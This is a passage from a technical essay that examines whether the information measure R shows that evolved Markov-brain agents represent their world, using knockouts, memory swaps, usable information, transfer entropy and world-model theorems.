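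Interfering with the memory gives stronger evidence than any such correlation. The simplest method is to knock out a node or a whole gate. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time from Markov brains that had evolved to perform one of two other tasks perfectly. In one task, 98 networks detected which way a stimulus was moving, and in the other, 71 networks identified which of five angles a sound came from. On average, 5.2 of 7.9 gates were essential for detecting motion and 7.1 of 9.1 for locating sound. The networks could lose any one of the remaining gates, about a third of the total in the first task and a fifth in the second, without making a mistake. Some of these gates may have been backups for each other, but even a perfect network can apparently contain parts that its behaviour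 doesn't depend on.

Knocking out a node by forcing it to 0 removes any information it held, but it can also put the network into combinations of states that it never normally reaches. Fitness may then drop because the gates respond badly to these combinations, even if the node held no information about the block.

A cleaner test would replace the agent's memory with its memory from another trial, so the memory state is still normal for the agent. For instance, an experimenter could stop a trial at step 10, copy in the memory from a randomly chosen trial with the same sensor reading at that step, and let the first trial continue. Each memory state still occurs as often with each reading as before, but at that step the memory carries no information about the block beyond the sensor reading, so R falls to zero. If fitness falls too, the agent was using the information. The result will depend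 on the timing, because an agent that loses its memory at step 3 has 17 more steps to look at the block again. Rare readings also leave few trials to swap between. For example, when an agent stands still, only two of the 80 trials produce the reading 0100 at any given step.

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert developed a general measure from this kind of scrambling. They use "syntactic information" for any statistical dependence between a system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part the system needs to keep existing. Rocks would last just as long if someone swapped them between fields, but birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if someone moved them to random places in the forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert quantify this effect with a "viability function", which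 measures how well a system maintains itself. They base theirs on entropy but allow other choices, and fitness is the obvious candidate for an evolved agent.

Scrambling everything shows only that some of the information matters. To find out which part, they choose a function φ that merges some states of the environment, and let the system's state depend only on the merged version:

p̂(m|e) = p(m|φ(e)).

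The system keeps all its information if φ merges nothing and none if φ merges everything. Among the functions that leave viability unchanged, they pick the one that preserves the least information, and they call what it preserves semantic information. In their example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food, which is 2.32 bits. It can eat any food within one location of itself, so it doesn't matter which of the middle three locations has the food. Merging these three doesn't change the agent's viability and leaves 1.37 bits, about 60 per cent of the original amount.

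The memory swap can work in the same way. If the experimenter swaps memories only between trials with the same block size, the agent keeps the information in its memory about size and loses the rest. The useful part of R at that step would be the smallest I(φ(E):M|S) that preserves fitness. This goes beyond Kolchinsky and Wolpert's version, which doesn't separate a system's sensors from its interior.

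There is some reason to expect the useful part of R to be smaller than the total. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) reports simulations of foragers whose sensors were made gradually less accurate. The loss of information hardly shortened the foragers' lives at first, but below a threshold they died sooner with every further loss. These foragers had more information about their surroundings than they needed, although the experiment degraded their senses, not their memory.

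### A code that only an outsider could read

Information can also be useless to an agent because of its format. R depends only on which situations the memory states distinguish, so any one-to-one recoding of those states leaves R unchanged, however convoluted the new code is.

An extreme case makes this clear. The twelve hidden and motor nodes of the 2013 networks have 4,096 joint states, more than enough to give each of the 1,600 recorded moments a state of its own. Suppose that a random numbering of the moments determined these states. The memory would then identify the moment, and with it the sensor reading and every concept in E. H(M), H(S,M) and H(E,S,M) would all equal log₂ 1,600, or 10.64 bits. In Kirkpatrick's formula, the last two cancel:

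R = H(S,E) + 10.64 − H(S) − 10.64 = H(E|S).

This is the maximum value of R. For the agent that stands still, it is 2.50 bits, about four times what the evolved networks reached. Three nodes that each held one concept (the block's size, side or direction) would also give 2.50 bits. A single gate could read the size from those three nodes, but reading it from the random numbering would take something like a list of 1,600 entries.

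No deterministic network could produce this numbering, because it starts every trial in the same state and so cannot give each of the 80 first moments its own number. In principle, though, a network with enough nodes could produce a weaker version by giving every history of sensor readings its own arbitrary state. Its R would then be as high as its sensors allow.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, addressed this problem by measuring information relative to an observer's abilities. Their example is encryption. If the encryption key is public, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both versions carry the same amount of ordinary information. For any realistic reader, the encrypted version is nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a set V of prediction rules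 that the observer can use, and define

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V achieves.

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the rule assigns to the true value y after seeing x. The usable information from X to Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), the improvement in prediction that X makes possible. If V contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing such as decrypting a message can create usable information, although it can't add mutual information.

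*Conditional probing* (2021) extends this approach to information beyond a baseline, by comparing a predictor that sees only the baseline with one that also sees the representation. With the sensors as the baseline, this gives a usable version of R:

R_V = H_V(E|S) − H_V(E|S,M).

For a Markov brain, V could contain all rules that read at most four nodes, since no gate can read more. Suppose five hidden nodes store the block's size as a parity. An odd number of them is on for a large block and an even number for a small one, and all patterns with the right parity are equally common. For the agent that stands still, R for size is then at its maximum of 0.88 bits, but R_V is 0 because any four of the five nodes carry no information about size. If one gate computes the XOR of four nodes and another copies the fifth, one step later the XOR of just two nodes gives the size, and R_V rises to its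 maximum. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding may have high total information but low usable information.

The best reply is that small networks have little opportunity to store information this way, and selection gives them little benefit for doing so. The perfect network that Marstaller and colleagues analysed has only eight working hidden and motor nodes, and their 256 joint states are too few to give each of 1,600 moments its own state. An R of about 0.6 bits is also far below what an arbitrary numbering would give. And a mutation that stores information in a form no gate can use gives the agent no extra offspring. This last argument fails when the experimenter rewards R, because unusable information then raises fitness as much as usable information.

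However, evolution does produce scrambled codes. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov brains to repeat a string of bits, each after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps. In 100 of 250 runs, the final network did this perfectly. To delay a bit, one of these networks stored its XOR with the next bit in one node and held the next bit in another. A gate then combined the two nodes to recover the original bit. Bohm and colleagues call this method cumbersome but say that it wasn't rare. In the four networks they show in detail, recovering an output never took more than three memory nodes, well below the number one gate can read. This is encouraging, but these networks could hardly have scored perfectly without being able to read the bits they had to repeat. The result is weaker evidence about information that a network stores but doesn't need.

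### Features that nobody listed

R can also be misleading because the experimenter decides what belongs in E. The 80 combinations of position, size and direction amount to 6.3 bits. The usual three concepts cover only 3 of these bits and leave out how far away the block is. Distance matters because the agent moves only one unit per step and may not reach the block in time. An agent could succeed because it remembers distance well, yet R would capture little of that memory.

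Bohm and colleagues used a longer list of ten features, which included whether to catch the block and combinations such as "moving left and to be caught". Late in a trial, however, their simplest perfect network reliably stored only which way to move. A list of facts about the block could easily miss this, because it is a fact about the agent's plans.

Including every detail of the environment in E would avoid such omissions, but R would also count irrelevant information. If E distinguishes all 1,600 moments, it includes the time step. An agent that stands still, with five nodes that count the steps of a trial and have no connection to the sensors, would then have an R of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. This is more than the 2.50 bits for a perfect memory of the block's size, side and direction under the usual E.

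Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method could avoid this problem. The experimenter can start with all the details and scramble them to find which ones matter. In the food-seeking example, nobody has to specify in advance that the middle three locations are equivalent, because testing would show that merging them doesn't affect viability. There are only 52 ways to merge five locations, so a computer can try them all. This isn't feasible for 80 combinations, but a program could merge two at a time and check fitness after each merger. The result may not be unique, because an agent that can manage with either of two facts is unharmed when only one is scrambled.

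The method still involves choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist picks the viability function, and the results also depend on the boundary between system and environment, the time span and the starting conditions. In the block-catching task, the simulation already settles most of these, and fitness is the quantity that selection acted on. This partly answers Albantakis's objection that R describes what is meaningful to the investigator.

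### When the agent puts the block where it is

The agent affects its environment as well as learning about it. Its moves help determine whether the block is to its left or right, and its memory can correlate with the block's side for that reason.

In a simpler hypothetical world, the block stays still and the agent starts beneath it. A probabilistic gate sets a hidden node to 0 or 1 at random. The agent then walks right if the node is 1 and left if it is 0, until its sensors no longer detect the block. Afterward, the block is on the agent's left if the node is 1 and on its right if the node is 0. The sensors read 0000 in both cases, so R for the block's side is a full bit, even though nothing about the block ever influenced the node.

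The node is still useful, because an agent that needs to return to the block can use it to determine which way to go. Returning is a representation-hungry problem, and knowing one's own moves is a good way to solve it. But the example undermines the assumption that R measures what an agent has learned through its senses.

One precaution is to report R separately for each concept. The agent can't change the block's size or direction, so correlations with them can't arise in this way. Its moves can still affect R for size and direction by changing what the sensors show. One of Bohm and colleagues' networks positioned itself so that, late in the trial, only three-unit blocks moving right activated a sensor. These were one in six blocks, so the sensor carried 0.65 bits. R leaves out this information, although the agent's own behaviour put it in the sensor.

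Another approach uses the order of events. Transfer entropy measures how much one variable's current state helps to predict another variable's next state, beyond what the other variable's own current state predicts. The flow from the environment to memory would be I(M_t+1 : E_t | M_t), and the flow from memory to the environment would be I(E_t+1 : M_t | E_t). In the simple world just described, only the flow from memory to the environment is above zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the flow from the environment to define the semantic information that a system acquires by observation, and they measure its value by scrambling that flow.

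However, transfer entropy can be unreliable without such intervention. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated it for every pair of nodes in their evolved Markov brains and compared the results with the networks' actual wiring and logic. They counted any value above zero as a sign of influence.

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Unconnected pairs wrongly flagged | 7.7% | 18.5% |
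| Correct detections per network | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False alarms per network | 19.0 | 45.1 |

Only about one in four of the influences detected in the motion networks was real, and fewer than one in five in the sound networks. The false-alarm rates were low, but most pairs of nodes don't influence each other, so a small percentage of those pairs still produced many false alarms. Some estimated influences pointed the wrong way, from a node to one that influenced it. Many real influences went undetected because of XOR and similar gates, whose inputs may individually reveal little or nothing about the output.

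These errors occurred even though the recordings were noise-free and covered every node for every possible input. But the recordings were short, with 64 snapshots of each motion network and 20 of each sound network, which makes accidental correlations likely. The 1,600 records from the block-catching task should be less vulnerable. R is also calculated from all memory nodes together, so it doesn't miss XOR codes as a pairwise measure does. Still, the results show that statistics from undisturbed behaviour can badly misstate what influences what, even in a tiny network with a fully known circuit.

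An intervention would settle the matter in the simple world. If an experimenter flips the node before the agent starts walking, the block ends up on the other side. If the experimenter moves the block to the other side after the walk, the node does not change.

### Can a memory be false?

Marstaller and colleagues want representations that can misrepresent, but R is an average over all recorded moments and doesn't identify the ones in which memory is wrong. The terms of that average are more informative. At a single moment, the contribution of memory is

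log₂ [p(e|s,m) / p(e|s)],

which compares the probability of the true state given sensors and memory with its probability given the sensors alone. The value is negative if the memory makes the truth look less likely. The table shows this for the earlier example in which the sensor and the memory are independent readings of a fair bit, each correct three times in four.

| Sensor | Memory | Steps out of 32 | Probability of the truth: sensor alone | Probability of the truth: sensor and memory | Contribution in bits |
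|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.26 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.32 |

The weighted average is the 0.14 bits calculated earlier. The memory would mislead an observer in 8 of the 32 steps, but R does not show this because the gains in the other steps are larger.

A state can mislead an observer without being false. It can be false only if it is supposed to mean something in particular, and a correlation doesn't establish that. For example, a memory that always holds the opposite of E has an R as high as that of a perfect copy, even though it would be wrong every time if it were supposed to match E.

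Node 12 of the perfect network shows the difficulty. In the two trials traced earlier, it is off for the large block and on for the small one when the agent has to choose between them. If "on" means "the block is small", the node is wrong for the first two steps of the large block's trial, when it is also on. But "on" could also mean "sensor 1 was off one step ago", which is true whenever the node is on in either trial. The calculation of R gives no basis for choosing between these readings.

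Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that information misrepresents when it has negative value, meaning that scrambling it would make the system better off. Their example is a mutant bacterium that detects the direction of food and swims away from it. But the bacterium seems to be right about where the food is and to respond badly to that information. Their criterion identifies harmful information but doesn't distinguish a false memory from a bad use of a true one.

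Another approach is teleosemantics, the philosophical theory that a trait's meaning depends on what it was selected for. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its ancestors' environment, and eating flies helped them survive. A spot therefore signals a fly to the frog, and the signal is false if the spot is something else. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach for their purposes because it applies only to systems with a history of selection, and they want a definition that doesn't depend on the past.

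Neither reason counts against using evolutionary history for Markov brains, which evolved by selection and have every mutation recorded in their line of descent. A researcher could find the ancestor in which node 12 acquired its present wiring and use swaps to test which correlation made that wiring advantageous. If the wiring spread because it separated small blocks from large ones, that would be a reason to say that the node means "small" and is sometimes wrong. The history won't always settle what a node means, because the mutation might have spread by chance or the node's role might have changed since. In lineages that evolved with a reward for R, it might not settle this at all, since selection there favoured any correlation with the listed features, whatever the agent did with it.

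## Does a rising R show that agents with goals need a model of their world?

People who say that an agent has a model of its world can mean three things. The agent may keep track of the present state of its surroundings, including parts its sensors don't currently register. It may be able to predict how its surroundings will change and how its own actions would change them. Or it may use such predictions to choose its actions. An agent can track a block without being able to predict where it will land, and it can predict well without using its predictions to choose what to do.

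R can show whether an agent tracks its environment, because it compares the agent's memory with the environment at the same moment. Recent definitions require more of a world model. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a world model covers the environment's hidden state, how that state produces observations, and how it changes in response to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, likewise reserve the term for models that predict, not representations of the current state alone. An agent with one node each for a block's size, side and direction would have the highest R that those concepts allow, yet its nodes would contain no rule about how blocks move.

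### Can a forward version of R detect prediction?

Marstaller and colleagues shifted R only backward, to compare memory with the environment's past. The same formula can look ahead:

R(t+k) = I(E at t+k : M at t | S at t).

The forward version of R is the information that an agent's current memory adds about the environment k steps later. In the block-catching task, it measures almost the same thing as ordinary R, though it seems to be a natural test of prediction. As with the backward versions, what memory adds about the block's size or direction is practically the same at every k, because only the block's position relative to the agent changes.

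If the agent stands still, the block's present position, size and direction determine all three at every later step, and vice versa. So if E distinguishes all 80 combinations, forward R equals present R for any k. With the usual three concepts, the two differ slightly. The table gives the values for the agent in earlier examples, which stands still and stores only its previous sensor reading.

| Steps ahead | Forward R for side, size and direction (bits) |
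|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary R) | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.56 |

The value at ten steps matches the present one because the world is 20 columns wide, so after ten steps a block has moved to the opposite side of the agent whichever way it went. At five steps, which side the block will be on depends on its direction and on whether it is close to the agent now, and the stored reading helps with both. This agent has a forward R of up to 0.65 bits even though it predicts nothing. An observer who knows how blocks move could use the agent's memory to make predictions, but the agent itself doesn't know how they move.

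Choosing a different k would not solve this problem. The rule that a block moves one column per step is the same in all 80 trials, and something that never varies has no entropy, so no version of R can show whether an agent has the rule. If the rule is anywhere in a Markov brain, it is in the gates, which stay the same throughout the agent's life, while R measures only the changing states of the nodes. If some blocks moved two columns per step, speed would be a feature the agent could hold in memory, but the rule for turning speed into a future position would still be in the gates.

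When the agent moves, forward R also includes information about changes the agent is about to cause, much as ordinary R can include correlations created by the agent's past moves. An experimenter could remove this effect by overriding the motors for k steps with a fixed sequence of moves and calculating forward R separately for each sequence. This would also come closer to measuring whether the agent has a model of what happens if it acts in a certain way.

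A successful agent may not need to predict where the block will land. The perfect network traced earlier catches a small block by moving right at the block's speed, so the block stays overhead until the trial ends. It has to determine the block's size and direction, but not its landing place.

### When does an agent need memory?

An agent needs memory if two situations produce the same sensor reading but require different actions, and nothing the agent can do will make the readings differ. If the same action suits both situations, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

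Suppose a lamp flashes at step 1, on the left or the right with equal probability. At step 2 everything is dark, and the agent must move to the side where the lamp flashed. A reactive agent has the same reading at step 2 in both cases. If it goes left with probability q, its success rate is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever the value of q. An agent with a single hidden node can store the side of the flash and always succeed. The table shows this case and two variations.

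| Version | Best reactive agent | Best agent with one bit of memory | R at step 2 with that memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally likely | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lamp flashes on the left in 7 of 10 trials | 70% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Both sides equally likely, sensor misreads 1 flash in 10 | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

In the second version, a reactive agent does better by always going to the more common side. Memory therefore helps less, and R drops accordingly from 1 bit to 0.88.

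In the example, when both sides are equally likely, an agent that chooses correctly with probability q must have an R of at least 1 − h(q) at step 2, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A success rate of 75 per cent requires 0.19 bits, 90 per cent requires 0.53 bits, and a perfect record requires the full bit. An agent that performs well must therefore have an R above zero, but an agent with a high R may still perform badly.

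### Agents that move instead of remembering

The argument depends on the agent having the same reading in both situations at step 2, and an agent that can move may be able to prevent this. Suppose the agent can take one step as soon as the lamp flashes and can sense the floor, which is dark to the left of its starting point and pale to the right. It steps towards the flash. At step 2, it goes left if the floor is dark and right if the floor is pale. This agent is purely reactive and always succeeds. The information about the lamp is in the agent's position, which its sensors register, so its R for the side of the lamp is zero.

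The general point is older than R. Nolfi found in 2002 that reactive agents in a simple model can cope with identical sensory states that require different responses. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, by Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, cites this finding against the common belief that such agents cannot, and compares reactive and nonreactive agents in active categorical perception. Marstaller and colleagues also cite Nolfi when they acknowledge that robotics without representations has made important strides.

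In their own version of the task, an agent without memory can catch all 40 small blocks by moving in response to its current sensor reading. It moves right when its sensors read 0100, moves left when they read 0010, and otherwise stands still. Only small blocks produce these two readings. A small block arriving from the left produces 1000, then 1100, then 0100. The agent then starts moving right at the same speed as the block, so the reading stays at 0100 and the block stays overhead. Blocks arriving from the right work the same way in mirror image. Some small blocks start over the agent and move past it at first, but the world wraps around, so they return in time to be caught.

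This reactive agent cannot dodge large blocks, so 18 of the 40 are overhead at step 20. It gets 62 of the 80 trials right, or 77.5 per cent, compared with 36 for an agent that ignores its sensors and 40 for one that avoids every block. There may be a better reactive agent. With eight possible readings and three possible moves, there are only 3⁸ = 6,561 deterministic reactive agents, and a computer could quickly test them all.

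None of them can be perfect, however. A perfect reactive agent must stand still when its sensors read 0000, because if it moved right, it would keep pace with any unseen small block moving right and never catch it, and likewise for the left. Suppose a large block moves right and starts just clear of the agent's right end. It travels round the world and reaches the agent's left end at step 12, so it has to pass over the agent in at most eight steps to be clear at step 20. A second large block, also moving right, starts at the agent's left end. The agent gets the same readings and makes the same moves as with the first block, so this block also passes in at most eight steps. It then travels round the world and is back overhead by step 20. It can't have passed a second time by then, because each passage takes at least five steps. The agent therefore catches at least one of the two large blocks.

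Random moves don't help, because an agent that never fails must succeed however those moves turn out. The proof supports Marstaller and colleagues' claim that the task requires memory, but it shows only that a perfect agent's moves must depend on something besides the current reading, which might be a count of the steps so far.

A search that fails to find a good reactive agent would be much weaker evidence, because the result depends on the search method. De Croon, van Dartel and Postma found in *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks* that evolutionary and reinforcement learning reached different levels of performance on active categorical perception.

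A perfect score proves that an agent uses some kind of memory, even if nobody measures R, but a score of 62 or less does not. Schossau and colleagues found that most populations got stuck at around 80 per cent of the maximum, close to what the reactive agent achieves. Some of these populations may have used a similar strategy, though the study doesn't report whether they did. If they did, their R doesn't explain how well they performed.

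### Theorems that assume the agent can see everything

An evolutionary experiment shows which agents evolved in a particular number of runs. The claim that competent agents need a model covers every possible agent, including those that never evolved, so it requires a mathematical proof. Several theorems seem to provide one.

The best-known theorem on this question is by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as a claim about the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest of these must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a simplified copy that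 merges some of the system's states but preserves the relations among the rest. The theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

Critics object that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than their paper's title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so some good regulators might not be models. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that the regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count the list of these responses as the model even if the response is the same for every state, so a heater that is always on could qualify if that were the best policy.

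The theorem doesn't imply that R must be above zero. A regulator that observes the system's state perfectly has no uncertainty left for its memory to reduce, so its R is exactly zero.

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about prediction. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states stay constant over time. The agent sees the current state in full and receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, an agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

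They then show how to extract the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent gets a choice between two goals: to make n attempts of which at most k lead to s′, or to make n attempts of which more than k do. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. If n is 100 and the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the probability is about 0.3. The error of the estimate is at most

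√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100 steps.

In this sense, an agent that can achieve many long goals must contain a predictive model, while an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need one. Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The extracted model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some of those goals.

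This doesn't imply an R above zero either, because the agent again sees everything. The model is in the fixed mapping from states and goals to actions, which in a Markov brain would be the gates. The theorem also doesn't apply to evolved block-catchers, because they pursue a single goal and an experimenter can't offer them a choice between two. R and the theorem concern different abilities, so a finding about one isn't evidence about the other. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

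### Beliefs when the agent cannot see everything

When an agent sees only part of its environment, the standard tool is the belief state. This is the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done so far:

b = p(state now | history).

For example, suppose a block-catching agent stands still and reads 1000, then 1100. It should believe that the block is moving right and is equally likely to be small or large. It can tell the size from its next reading. The belief state is a sufficient summary of the history, so an agent that keeps it can forget everything else without losing anything useful for predicting or acting. No other memory built from the same history can therefore have a higher R.

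*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes from this that memory is a theoretical necessity when observations are partial. That doesn't follow for every goal, because the belief state shows that a certain kind of memory is enough to act optimally, but not that an agent needs it. The agent that steps towards the lamp has no memory and sees only part of its world, but it succeeds every time.

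The conclusion does hold for prediction. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, define a world model as a process whose current state, together with the current action, tells an observer as much about the next outcome as the whole history would. The latest observation is such a model only if earlier observations don't improve the prediction of the next one. In block catching they do improve it, because a reading of 1100 can be followed by several different readings, and the reading before it helps narrow them down. An exact model of this task therefore requires memory, although catching every small block does not. The definition also always counts a complete record of the history as a world model. An agent that stored every reading and move without processing them would have a model in this sense, and also the highest possible R for that history.

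Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem for agents with partial observations. They model the agent and its environment as deterministic machines that influence each other, and an observer decides which combined states count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of successful states that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. The theorem shows that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and observations.

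So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so always has the same "belief". A single state has no entropy, so the doorstop's R is zero. A reactive agent's R is also zero. In their framework the agent acts before it receives a reading, so a reactive agent's internal state is a copy of its last reading, and the beliefs assigned to it change only when its readings do. They also describe a detective whose internal state follows the clues, and whose R could be well above zero. Their theorem applies to both the doorstop and the detective and doesn't distinguish between them.

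Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result by Richens and colleagues to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random. He points out that the extended result covers even an environment in which every state looks the same. To achieve the goals in the proof, an optimal agent there makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. It must know the environment's probabilities to make that choice, but it doesn't have to keep track of where it is. The theorem therefore implies that the agent has predictive knowledge, but not that its R is above zero.

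He also gives an example in which randomness replaces memory. Two states look identical to the agent but require different actions to reach the goal. A reactive agent that always responds to the same reading in the same way never reaches the goal, while one that acts at random eventually does. Acting at random works here because the agent has unlimited time. In block catching it has 20 steps, and in the lamp example it has one chance.

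### A theorem that does require R

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to showing that agents need R. Nayebi compares pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to place the same bet, so after at least one of them it will lose more often than it should.

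The loss depends on how clear-cut the bets are. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90 per cent after the first history and 10 per cent after the second. An agent that remembers which history occurred wins nine times in ten, while one that doesn't wins half its bets on average, which is 44 per cent fewer. If the outcomes are certain, as in the lamp example, the agent without memory wins half as often as it could. Nayebi's general formula for the minimum loss multiplies these values by how often such pairs occur among the agent's tests.

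If E distinguishes all the states that matter, an agent that loses less often than one without memory must have an R above zero in those tests. If its memory carried no information about the environment beyond the current sensor reading, the agent couldn't use it to tell which bet was better after a given history, and would lose as often as one without memory. If E included fewer concepts, R could miss this information.

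Nayebi's assumptions explain why reactive agents are not counterexamples. After the agent places its bet, the environment carries out a prescribed sequence of actions, so the agent can't step towards the lamp or keep pace with the block to make its sensor readings less ambiguous. His theorem is about questions that an agent must answer immediately, while a block-catching agent has some control over which questions it faces. The theorem also requires an agent to remember only the distinctions that its tests reward, so an agent whose tests never depend on a block's direction has no need to remember it.

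A related result shows that if two agents lose almost none of these bets, and their memories make only the distinctions the bets require, they must have the same memory states up to relabelling. R doesn't depend on how memory states are labelled, so both agents would have the same R in those tests. Evolved Markov brains don't meet these conditions, since nothing keeps them from storing more than they need. But for a given task, a researcher could calculate the R of the smallest memory that allows perfect performance and see how much an evolved agent's R exceeds it.

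### Testing whether predictions guide actions

None of these theorems shows that an agent plans. Evidence that a belief affects what a network does next has to come from changing the belief and observing the result. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, did this with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by two interacting simulated agents. They could read the correct belief state about each agent from the network's internal activity almost perfectly. When they replaced one of these beliefs with the belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those the new belief called for. The same intervention did not work for some other sequence-generating processes.

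These networks only make predictions, so the experiment shows that they use what they track to predict but doesn't test planning. The equivalent experiment for a block-catcher is the memory swap described earlier. Richens and colleagues warn against treating such interventions as proof of a world model, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to them already assumes that it has one.

Planning would require another kind of test, because a block-catcher's goal is built into its wiring. Two more sensors could tell the agent which blocks to catch in each trial: only small ones, only large ones, all of them or none. Researchers could let agents evolve with three of these instructions and then test them on the fourth. An agent with a fixed response to each familiar combination of instruction and block would succeed only by chance, while an agent that worked out what to do from the block's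 size and direction and the current goal might do better. Comparing the R of agents that passed and failed would show whether R is related to this ability.
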